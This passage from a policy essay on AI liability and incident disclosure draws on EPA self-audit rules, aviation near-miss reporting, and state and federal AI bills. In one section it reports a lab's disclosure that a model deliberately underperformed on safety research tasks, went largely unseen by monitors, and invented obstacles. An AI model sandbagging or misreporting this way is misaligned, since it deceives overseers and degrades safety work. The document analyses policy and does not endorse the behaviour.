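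Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw. If it isn't repaired, the flaw has a 50% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and repairing it costs $5 million. Testing and repair cost $2.5 million on average and prevent $5 million of expected harm, so the lab should test. Under strict liability it will, because it would otherwise expect to pay $5 million in damages. But if a court holds the lab liable only for failing to fix flaws it knew about, a lab that never tests pays nothing, and testing would cost it $2.5 million without saving it any money. If the court also treats skipping a reasonable test as negligence, a lab that skips the test faces the expected $5 million again, so testing is cheaper.

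Insurance can again give labs a reason not to look for danger. A lab that doesn't know how dangerous its model is can buy cover at an average price, but one that has found a serious danger may have to pay much more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that when insurance is available, learning about a risk can leave a company worse off under either liability rule, even if the information is free.

A company with a legal duty to test can't choose to stay ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should also make them disclose everything they find, because the disclosure requirement could no longer discourage testing. But regulators rarely know enough to specify every useful test. US rules have required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not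 for poisonous smoke. Similarly, a law could require labs to test for hacking ability but not for a danger its drafters hadn't imagined. Regulators still depend on labs to test for such dangers voluntarily, so it matters what happens to a lab that finds one.

### Pollution audits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a program called the Audit Policy since 1995 for companies that discover their own violations. The EPA divides a civil penalty into a gravity-based amount, which reflects the seriousness of the violation, and an amount equal to what the company gained by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays no gravity-based penalty, and one that meets all but the first has that penalty reduced by 75%. The EPA may still collect the economic gain in both cases.

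| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | The company found the violation through an audit or a compliance system |
| Voluntary discovery | It did not find it through monitoring that the law already required |
| Prompt disclosure | It told the EPA in writing within 21 days, or sooner if the law says so |
| Independence | It reported before a regulator would probably have found out |
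| Correction | It fixed the problem within 60 days in most cases |
| Prevention | It took steps to stop the violation from happening again |
| No repeat violations | The site had no similar violation in three years, and the owner no pattern of them in five |
| No excluded violations | The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger and broke no order or settlement |
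| Cooperation | The company worked with the EPA |

Companies that disclose possible crimes and meet the applicable conditions can also avoid a recommendation for prosecution. The EPA promises not to routinely request companies' audit reports, so an honest internal audit is less likely to start an investigation. EPA (2000) revised the policy, effective May 11 of that year, and kept the same two levels of reduction.

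Even the full reduction can be too small to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose a violation carries a gravity-based penalty of $1 million and saved the company $300,000. With a 20% chance of detection, staying silent costs $260,000 on average. A company that reports and qualifies for the full reduction pays back the $300,000, and one that qualifies for 75% pays $550,000. Leaving aside the fear of prosecution, reporting with the full reduction is cheaper than silence in this example only if the company saved less than $250,000. This suggests the policy should work best for violations that saved companies little.

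The record fits that prediction. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) count nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had failed to install required pollution equipment, but the typical disclosure was minor, such as a missing report on chemical emissions.

The evidence is mixed on whether inspections prompt companies to disclose violations. Earlier research cited by Toffel and Short found that facilities that had recently faced heavier scrutiny were more likely to report themselves. *Corporate Self Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not used the policy, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions encouraged companies to disclose. But regulators had caught every company in the comparison group breaking the law, so those companies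 had probably been inspected often too, which could hide an effect.

In a working paper, Toffel and Short tested whether disclosure led to better conduct by matching 688 facilities that reported violations with similar ones that had not, for a total sample of 19,986. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and tank ruptures, than expected from the comparison group. That is about 0.35 fewer a year, from an average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected them 17% less often.

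Only facilities with clean records clearly improved. Their abnormal releases fell by 23%, and so did their inspections. At facilities with recent violations, releases fell by 7%, which could easily be chance, and inspections showed no detectable change. The difference between the two groups' improvements was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). The later journal version, Toffel and Short (2011), also found that companies that disclosed and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance.

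Matching can't rule out that managers who chose to disclose were already planning to run their plants better. The facilities also reported their own release data. Still, the results are encouraging for a regulator worried about being fooled, because inspectors relaxed only toward the companies that improved. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a later study of hundreds of facilities in which Short found that promises to self-police improved compliance under certain conditions, and that watching companies worked better than warning them. A lab that reports its own failures may deserve a lower fine, but it should still expect inspections.

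### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash, but the warning never reached the TWA pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

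NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. Analysts read each report, remove identifying details and return a receipt to the sender. They warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards and add many of the anonymized reports to a public database. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA does not remove names from those reports.

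The FAA can still learn of a violation another way, such as from radar data. It may then record the violation, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

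In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the waiver sets r at zero, which should weaken deterrence. The waiver does little damage in aviation because it covers only honest mistakes and because a pilot who makes a serious mistake may die in a crash. A lab's managers usually face much less personal danger from a model's failure, so a complete waiver would be riskier in AI.

NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. That volume is good evidence that people trust the system, but weaker evidence that it prevents crashes. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 government audit that found the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" to measure the system's effectiveness. The reports also can't establish how common an error is, because nobody knows how many people chose not to file.

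### What the AI laws protect

The state AI acts differ from both programs in what they cover and what a company gains by reporting.

| | EPA Audit Policy | Aviation reporting | State AI acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of reports | Violations | Mostly errors and near misses | Incidents involving actual harm, and some deception by models |
| Deadline | 21 days | 10 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
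| Recipient | The enforcer | NASA | A state office |
| Benefit for the reporter | 75% or 100% off the gravity-based penalty | No fine or suspension | No set reduction |

All three acts exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but the lab keeps its own copy, and none of the acts stops an injured person's lawyer from demanding it in discovery. New York's office may also pass a report to the attorney general, who can sue the lab. NASA collects the aviation reports largely to prevent that kind of transfer.

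The acts are also poorly suited to learning from near misses. They require reports mainly after harm has occurred, when victims and investigators may find out anyway, and they neither require nor expressly protect a report like Lab A's. Aviation rules, by contrast, protect reports of near misses but not reports of accidents.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defense if it discovered its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This gives companies less reason to avoid testing for fear of what they might find.

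But the Texas defense applies only to the act's own penalties, which run up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured, so it would not help Lab A against a negligence suit. The defense also depends on how the company found the violation and doesn't expressly require the company to report or fix it. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, but the attorney general has to learn of the violation first. Adding the EPA's conditions on disclosure and correction would fill that gap.

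If the law required AI labs to test for danger, it would need a separate rule for how to treat what those tests reveal. The EPA doesn't reduce penalties for violations found through legally required monitoring, which is reasonable because the company had no choice about looking. If AI law copied that condition, each new mandatory test would remove protection for whatever it revealed. A lab doesn't need a reward for running a required test, but it may still need a reason to report an ambiguous result fully.

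### When warnings become evidence

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit cites public warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

That complaint might lead executives to say less in public, but it is poor evidence for keeping incident reports secret, because the leaders made these warnings openly, often while asking for legislation or explaining their companies' purpose. A rule that kept such statements out of court would let a company warn lawmakers of a catastrophe and then tell a judge that nobody had foreseen one. The plaintiffs also sued all five developers together, so a lab that had warned less might still have been sued.

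A detailed technical admission is a better test of whether labs need protection. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research, with no sign of it in its answers. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and the company didn't find the exact cause.

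Twelve days after this unflattering disclosure, California sued OpenAI over its assurances about monitoring, among other matters. A lawyer in any such case would want to quote a company's admission that its monitors had missed something. It is also unclear whether the state acts required a report. Staff had seen the model invent obstacles during their work, which might count as deception outside a test, but the reporting duty was written for much more dangerous conduct.

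OpenAI published anyway, so the legal risk does not stop every disclosure. The company may have wanted help from outside researchers or credit for candor, or it may have expected the story to leak. We can't tell from one published report how many others stayed private, and a lab might be more willing to describe a puzzling research result than a theft that exposed its customers.

### Secrecy and forgiveness

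Confidential reporting can hide dangers from people who need to know about them. If Lab A privately tells a regulator that its model can break into hospital networks, hospitals gain nothing unless someone warns them. A regulator could also withhold an embarrassing report, particularly one about a company that the government relies on. And a company that can avoid a penalty by confessing may take less care.

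Kaplow and Shavell's formula partly addresses the complaint about forgiveness. Serious public harm is hard to conceal, so p, the probability of detection, is high. If investigators would find a $1 million violation nine times in ten, the reporter should pay up to $900,000, a discount of only 10%. The EPA's independence condition has a similar effect, because a company that confesses when inspectors are about to find the violation gets no reduction.

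The formula works less well for grave failures that are easy to hide. A lab might discover that a foreign state had copied its model weights, with only a 5% chance that anyone else would find out. A purely financial rule would cut the penalty by 95% if the lab reported the theft, even though it is one of the most dangerous events in the industry. Lawmakers could reasonably refuse to cut the penalty that far and instead raise p, the chance of discovery, through audits, required security logs and protection for employees who report concerns. They could also penalize concealment much more heavily than the original failure.

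The exclusions in the two older programs deal with much of what remains. The EPA gives no relief for serious actual harm, and the aviation program excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. Both restrict relief for repeat offenders, and the EPA can still take back the money a company gained from a violation. An AI program that kept these limits would lose few useful reports, because the public would hear about most of the excluded incidents anyway. There is also a reason to keep some burden on companies that disclose. Toffel and Short argue that a regulator can learn something about a company from its disclosure only if a careless company would find disclosing too burdensome to imitate, and complete immunity would make it easy for everyone.

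Secrecy should be narrower than penalty relief. A law could protect the report but not the facts in it, so that a plaintiff could not use Lab A's letter to the state but could still obtain the test logs and question the engineers. The lab would also have to warn anyone in immediate danger, whether or not the report stayed secret. The lab could still face some lawsuits under these rules, and whether it should have a defense against injury claims is a separate question.

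Removing names from reports, as NASA does, would be harder in AI. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a report that a model had broken into Hugging Face would have identified OpenAI. SB 53 instead requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report, starting in 2027, with anonymized and combined information about critical safety incidents. A yearly summary may protect companies well enough, but it is too slow to help a rival lab with the same flaw. The office could send other developers a technical warning within days and publish a fuller account after they had fixed the problem.

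The EPA denies relief for a violation that may have presented an imminent and substantial danger. That exclusion would need rewriting before it was used in an AI law, because a strict reading of similar words could exclude Lab A's test result, which is what a regulator would most want to see. The exclusion should depend on what the company did after it found the danger. Lab A held the model back while it built safeguards, so its report would still be protected. Lab B found the same ability and released the model on schedule, so it should not be able to gain immunity by reporting the test afterward.

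## Liability protection for companies that meet a safety standard

Suppose Lab A releases its model after the six-week delay, and a hacker later uses it to shut down a hospital chain's network. The hospitals lose $40 million and sue the lab for negligence. Even if the law keeps Lab A's report to the state out of court, the lab still has to answer the claim. The weeks it spent building safeguards should help its defense, but the hospitals' lawyers can also use some of its precautions against it.

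### How negligence law treats a careful company

A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would in the same circumstances. California law makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill", according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI liability bill. This kind of duty already applies to frontier AI developers, according to an article in Lawfare, although legislators can change it. If the hacker got past reasonable safeguards, Lab A owes the hospitals nothing.

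Lab A may have trouble in court if its own rules require more than reasonable care. If those rules required ten tests and the lab ran nine, the hospitals' lawyers could show the rules to the jury. Most US courts accept a company's internal rules as evidence but don't treat them as the legal standard, partly because companies would otherwise write fewer of them. Jurors may still treat the rules as the standard.

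A company can also take on a legal duty by starting something it was not required to do. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railroad kept a watchman at a crossing although no law required one. The watchman failed to give a timely warning, and a train hit a truck. A passenger in the truck who had known about the watchman and relied on him won damages. Similarly, if Lab A promised to warn hospitals about new attacks and they cut back their own monitoring as a result, the lab could be liable for carelessly failing to warn them. Someone who had never heard of the promise would find it much harder to show reliance.

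Following industry custom doesn't guarantee protection from liability either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because neither had a working radio to receive weather warnings. Only one company regularly equipped its tugs with radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, writing that some precautions are so important that "their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." Lab B therefore can't escape liability just by showing that most labs test as little as it does.

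US evidence law already protects companies that make repairs after an injury. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use such a repair to prove that the company was negligent before the injury. Without this rule, a company might leave a danger in place to avoid seeming to admit fault. But if Lab A denied that a safeguard was feasible, the hospitals could use a later repair to show that it was. They could also use the repair to contradict a witness. Many courts admit a company's own investigation of what went wrong. The rule also doesn't cover precautions that a company took before the injury, such as Lab A's delay or a safeguard it had added only to a newer model.

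Courts have barely begun to apply tort law to frontier AI. The Institute for Law & AI warns that conventional reasonable-care analysis may be inadequate for the most significant risks. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability law, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. This would help hospitals that can't examine how a model works, but it would also make careful labs less sure that their care will protect them from liability. That uncertainty is one reason companies ask legislators for protection.

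### From evidence to immunity

The hospitals' claim, with some facts added, shows how much protection a statute can give. An independent certifier had approved Lab A's model, but the certifier's standard didn't cover the attack the hacker used. Two weeks before the break-in, an engineer had emailed a manager a warning about that attack, and the lab did nothing. Under ordinary negligence law, the jury finds Lab A careless, and the lab pays the full $40 million.

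| Protection for certified models | What happens in court | Lab A pays | Hospitals bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs the certificate against the email and finds negligence | $40 million | $0 |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The hospitals use the email to overcome the presumption | $40 million | $0 |
| Affirmative defense | Lab A proves that it had a certificate, and the email no longer matters | $0 | $40 million |
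| Damages cap of $10 million | The jury finds negligence, and the judge reduces the award | $10 million | $30 million |
| Immunity | The judge dismisses the case, perhaps before the hospitals obtain the email | $0 | $40 million |

The biggest difference is whether the court still has to decide if Lab A was careful. It does under evidence of care, a presumption or a cap, but under an affirmative defense or immunity it decides only whether the lab had a certificate.

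A presumption that a company took reasonable care may add little protection, because plaintiffs in a negligence case already have to prove carelessness. It matters more if the statute requires unusually strong proof to overcome it. A cap leaves these hospitals better off than the affirmative defense does, but legislators can apply a cap to every claim, including claims against companies that met no standard.

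### How California's protection shrank

In March 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed in SB 813 that the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would have made a certificate in force at the time of an injury an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. According to the bill's findings, reducing litigation risk encourages investment and promotes "heightened care".

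The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity". The defense would have covered companies that used a certified model as well as those that built it. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system, puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee thought such companies would avoid examining certified models, because anything they learned might later make the harm look intentional.

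Another concern was that certifiers competing for developers' business would have a reason to lower their standards. Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. A coalition of consumer and child-advocacy groups added that a developer would keep its liability protection even while the attorney general was moving to revoke its certifier's status.

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The presumption covered only developers, and a plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version, dated May 1. By January 2026 the presumption no longer appeared in the bill summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), although the document's cost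 estimate still mentioned it. TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill throughout, now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives."

Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a model's audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law does not require developers to have audits or create liability solely for failing to meet a standard. It takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, but the state has until 2028 to write the criteria for designating auditors.

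In a year and a half, California went from an affirmative defense to the weakest protection in the table. The final clause comes close to restating existing law, since the Consumer Attorneys of California had argued from the start that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards as proof of care. The clause also covers unfavorable audits, so if an auditor had criticized Lab A's safeguards, the hospitals could argue that the audit was relevant.

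### Immunity for catastrophes in Illinois

SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. A developer that met these conditions would be protected even if it had been careless. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify through the EU or federal agreements described earlier.

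The immunity covered only critical harms, defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would not have protected Lab A in the hospital case, where a human hacker did $40 million of damage. But it would have stopped families from suing if a model acting on its own killed 100 people through its developer's carelessness, though not if it killed 99.

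A $1 billion loss wouldn't bankrupt OpenAI, which takes in several times that in a quarter. This weakens one argument for such a threshold, that the largest disasters could bankrupt a developer. The bill also created no fund to compensate victims who could no longer sue.

Developers would have written the standard themselves. Each developer's protocol had to explain "whether and how" it would use outside testers, so a developer could meet that requirement by saying it would use none. Like SB 53, the bill would have penalized a lab that ran nine tests after promising ten, but not a lab that promised only two and ran them. The penalty could have been much larger than a $1 million fine, though, because the lab could have lost its immunity in a billion-dollar case.

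OpenAI backed the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), which cites an article in Wired. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed it, and that experts thought it took a markedly weak approach to corporate liability and was unlikely to pass. The bill stalled in the Senate, which extended its committee deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). That same month, the legislature passed SB 315, an audit law that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

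### Congress and the RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced a federal safe harbor bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). It would give developers immunity for errors that their AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a technical description of the product and its governing instructions, and clearly tell professionals about its known limitations. The immunity would override state law but would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

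If an AI system misreads a scan and a patient is harmed, the doctor remains responsible for having checked the result. A negligent doctor pays, but if the doctor took reasonable care and the developer didn't, the patient bears the loss. Lummis said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). That's a fair description, since the bill would not protect Lab A in the hospitals' lawsuit, where the user was a hacker.

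The bill has two unusual features that could help prevent a low standard. A developer must describe its product at least as rigorously as its industry peers do, so the standard rises when they improve. But it stays low if all the peers are lax, which is the problem Judge Hand saw with the tugboats. A developer can also lose its immunity if it doesn't update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new type of failure and the omission causes a later injury. However, a developer that discloses the failure keeps its immunity even if it never fixes the problem.

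The bill has attracted little support. The American Institute of Physics's page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after its introduction. The affirmative defense in the Banks and Schiff bill applies only to antitrust claims. In June 2026, two House members released a draft "Great American AI Act," under which licensed outside organizations would audit frontier developers twice a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the audits would be used for enforcement, and a federal center could refer the findings to the attorney general.

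Around the beginning of October 2026, several senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

### Ohio's defense for data breaches

Ohio has had a comparable defense for data security since 2018. Under its Data Protection Act, a business has an affirmative defense if victims of a data breach sue it in tort for failing to use reasonable security. To qualify, the business must write and follow a security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The required scope of the program depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data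 and the cost of better tools. When the publisher revises a framework, the business has one year to update its program. Unlike the Texas defense for companies that test their own AI, Ohio's applies to private lawsuits.

There is little evidence on whether the act has prevented breaches. The question is hard to study because businesses don't discover or report every breach, and a national company usually runs the same security program in every state. A business may also adopt a framework to satisfy its insurer or customers rather than to gain a legal defense. The act is therefore more useful as a model for drafting other laws than as proof that such defenses make companies safer.

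AI also lacks an equivalent of the detailed security frameworks that made the Ohio approach practical. Those frameworks already existed in 2018, so Ohio only had to list them. Business groups quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called today's AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it had no comprehensive standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. A state that offered a strong defense now would have to tie it to standards that experts haven't yet tested.

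### Rewarding compliance or keeping liability

Supporters of liability protection want to reward companies that let outsiders verify that they are being careful. A group of academics and civil society experts who backed the first AI version of SB 813 argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency, and that companies would have a reason to follow them. Companies would also know in advance what the law expected of them, whereas a jury decides what was reasonable only after an accident, and another jury may disagree.

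Dean Ball concedes in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that the law might eventually define reasonable care clearly enough to protect companies in all but egregious cases, but he doubts that liability works so neatly in practice. The newsletter's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* cites existing liability waivers for COVID vaccines, rocket launches, cell towers and internet platforms. But some of those waivers come with another way to pay victims. A federal program compensates people seriously injured by COVID vaccines, and launch companies must carry insurance for damage to others.

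Opponents say a certificate should inform a court's judgment without replacing it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared a "check-the-box" approach in which a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new dangers. The Institute for Law & AI adds that governments have limited expertise in AI risk, and that liability makes up for this by giving companies a financial reason to use their own expertise.

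Amodei wrote in November 2026 that compliance should not shield companies from liability, although a shield would save his company money. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He also says liability is not enough on its own. A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit can't fully deter a catastrophe that large.

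The two sides agree that a company's compliance should count in its favor in court, but they disagree about what should happen when the standard turns out to be wrong. Under the first version of SB 813, victims would bear the harm from a weak standard. Under the version that became law, a developer could meet every published requirement and still lose in court, which weakens its reason to seek an audit.

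### Why a low standard becomes a ceiling

A simple model shows how much depends on where the law sets the standard. Let x be the amount a lab spends on care, in millions of dollars, and suppose that the expected harm to other people is 400/x. The total cost to society is

x + 400/x

which is lowest at x = 20, where care and expected harm each cost $20 million. Now suppose that a lab owes nothing if it spends at least z, and pays for all the harm it causes if it spends less. Its own expected cost is

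x + 400/x, if x < z
x, if x ≥ z

Once the lab spends z on care, spending more does not reduce the damages it owes. It therefore never exceeds z unless customers or employees reward it for doing so. The table shows how much the lab chooses to spend, in millions of dollars, under different standards.

| Standard (z) | Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 80 | 85 |
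| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | 13 | 43 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the standard is 5, the lab does the minimum and other people bear $80 million of expected harm. If it is 50, the lab ignores the safe harbor, because it is cheaper to spend $20 million and pay for the remaining harm than to qualify.

Ordinary negligence law follows the same formula, except that a court chooses z after the accident. If courts reliably chose 20, labs would spend 20 without any statute. Supporters of a safe harbor can reply that courts aren't reliable, and that a lab that can't predict z may waste money on defensive measures or give up on meeting it. A statute that fixed z at 20 would then be an improvement, but fixing it at 5 would more than double the total cost, and legislators don't know the right number any better than courts do.

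### Designs that reward care beyond the standard

A lab has a reason to exceed a low standard if meeting the standard protects it only partly from liability. Suppose that z is 5 but plaintiffs can still recover a quarter of the harm, because they overcome a presumption in one case out of four. The lab minimizes x + 100/x by spending 10, twice what the standard requires, and expected harm falls from $80 million to $40 million. This is a good argument for a presumption that plaintiffs can realistically overcome.

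Standards also have to keep up with the technology. If more capable models raise the expected harm to 1600/x, the best level of care rises from 20 to 40. A lab protected at the old standard of 20 would stay there, leaving $80 million of expected harm when it could reduce that to $40 million at a reasonable price. Ohio's one-year deadline for following revised standards addresses this, though AI can change a lot in a year. A shorter deadline would force labs to follow revisions that experts had hardly tested. Lawmakers could instead make each certificate expire after a few months, or whenever the developer significantly changes the model.

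Outside certification prevents a lab from writing an easy standard for itself, as SB 3444 would have allowed. It works only if the certifier can refuse approval without losing business. The final SB 813 requires the state to consider whether an auditor is independent of the company it assesses, and bars designated auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result. But a company can still choose the auditor it expects to be most lenient. A state could assign auditors to companies at random, if there were enough qualified ones. Another useful rule, in the first AI version of SB 813, let the attorney general revoke a certifier's status if a model it had approved caused significant harm.

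An earlier draft of SB 813 had two standards, a minimum for legal compliance and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that the advanced standard would give developers who exceed the minimum "a credible way to show it." The final law has no advanced standard. If lawmakers offer stronger liability protection, they could reserve it for companies that meet an advanced standard, so that meeting only the minimum would give a company no advantage in court.

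Protection should also end when a company knows about a danger and does nothing. In the hospitals' case, suppose the repair would have cost Lab A $2 million and prevented $30 million of expected harm. A complete shield would give the lab no financial reason to make the repair, but the lab would make it if the shield excluded dangers the lab knew about and failed to fix. Utah's 2021 data-security law similarly denies a business its defense if it knew of a threat, didn't act within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result.

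If the safe harbor excludes only dangers a company knew about, it can discourage the company from looking for them, just as disclosure duties can. The exception should therefore also cover dangers that reasonable continued testing would have found. This brings back some of the uncertainty that the safe harbor was meant to remove, because a court would have to decide what testing was reasonable. But the court would judge only the testing, not the company's entire conduct, and a certifier could specify much of that testing in advance.

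### Protecting the extra care itself

Liability protection that both labs can obtain doesn't reward Lab A for being more careful than Lab B, and it can even make waiting less attractive. In the first example, waiting spared Lab A $20 million of harm (V). Suppose that $18 million of that was lawsuits, and that a new law gives both labs complete immunity. Lab A no longer faces the $15 million of legal risk that its disclosures created (D). But waiting also no longer saves it the $18 million, because nobody could have sued it for shipping early. Waiting now costs Lab A $73 million instead of $70 million.

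Lawmakers could better address the problem with a narrower rule that extends the idea behind Rule 407 to precautions a company takes before an injury. The hospitals could not cite Lab A's delay, or a promise that went beyond the law, as proof that reasonable care required the same. They could still use the lab's documents, including the engineer's email, to show that it knew about a danger and ignored it. Because the rule would leave the ordinary standard of care unchanged, it would not give labs a reason to be less careful.

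The rule would still need to let plaintiffs cite Lab A's precautions when they sue Lab B, because a careful company's practice is often the best evidence that its rivals could have done more. In the 1932 T.J. Hooper case, for example, one tugboat company's use of radios helped show that other tug owners could have used them too.

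## Lighter supervision for companies that volunteer

Liability protection helps Lab A only if someone sues it, but a regulator can offer a more immediate benefit by supervising the lab less. The lab accepts a standard it could legally refuse in return for fewer inspections, an easier way to prove that it follows the law, or smaller fines for lapses. In the earlier sum, this is a form of credit for restraint (C). Unlike the EPA's Audit Policy, which forgives past violations, these exchanges reward promises about future conduct, so the regulator has to decide how far to trust a company before knowing whether the company will keep them.

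The reward is usually modest. If Lab A avoids five official requests for information a year, each of which would have taken $1 million of its lawyers' and engineers' time, it saves $5 million. That offsets a sixth of the $30 million that oversight adds to the cost of its caution, and none of the $60 million it loses to competitors. Yet hundreds of companies have joined such programs, which suggests they had other reasons for joining.

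### The threat behind a voluntary agreement

One reason companies volunteer is to avoid a mandate. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled this in a 1998 paper, "Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?" A regulator and a company bargain over how much the company will reduce pollution. If they can't agree, the legislature imposes a mandate with probability p. The same reduction costs more under a mandate because the company has less freedom to choose the cheapest method, so both sides can gain by agreeing first.

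Let a be the effort in a voluntary agreement and m the effort that a mandate would require. The company accepts the agreement if it costs no more than the mandate would on average:

voluntary cost of a ≤ p × mandatory cost of m

The regulator accepts if the agreement leaves society at least as well off as waiting for the legislature:

benefit of a − voluntary cost of a ≥ p × (benefit of m − mandatory cost of m)

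For example, suppose each unit of effort is worth $20 million to the public, and *a* units cost the company $*a*² million if it volunteers and $1.25*a*² million under a mandate. The best mandate requires 8 units and costs the company $80 million.

| Chance of a mandate (p) | Least effort the regulator accepts | Most effort the company accepts | Average effort with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
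| 100% | 5.5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Bargaining power determines where the agreement falls between the two limits. A regulator that can make a final offer gets more effort than it could expect by waiting, and one that has to take what the company offers gets less. When a mandate is unlikely, even the toughest regulator gets only 2.8 units, about a third of what the mandate would have required. That may still be better than waiting for a law that will probably never pass. Segerson and Miceli also considered subsidies, which can persuade a company to volunteer when the threat is weak, but the government has to fund them through taxes, which have their own costs.

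A threat to regulate a whole industry also lets some companies free ride. Suppose Congress will pass a law that costs each of six labs $30 million unless at least four of them volunteer for precautions costing $20 million each. If exactly four volunteer, none of them gains by quitting, because the law would then pass and cost the quitter $10 million more than the precautions. The two labs that stayed out pay nothing. Na Li Dawson and Segerson showed in 2008 that partial agreements like this can last despite the free riders. But if there is only a 50% chance that Congress would pass the law, each lab's expected cost from the threat is $15 million, which is less than the cost of the precautions, so no lab volunteers.

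### The 33/50 program

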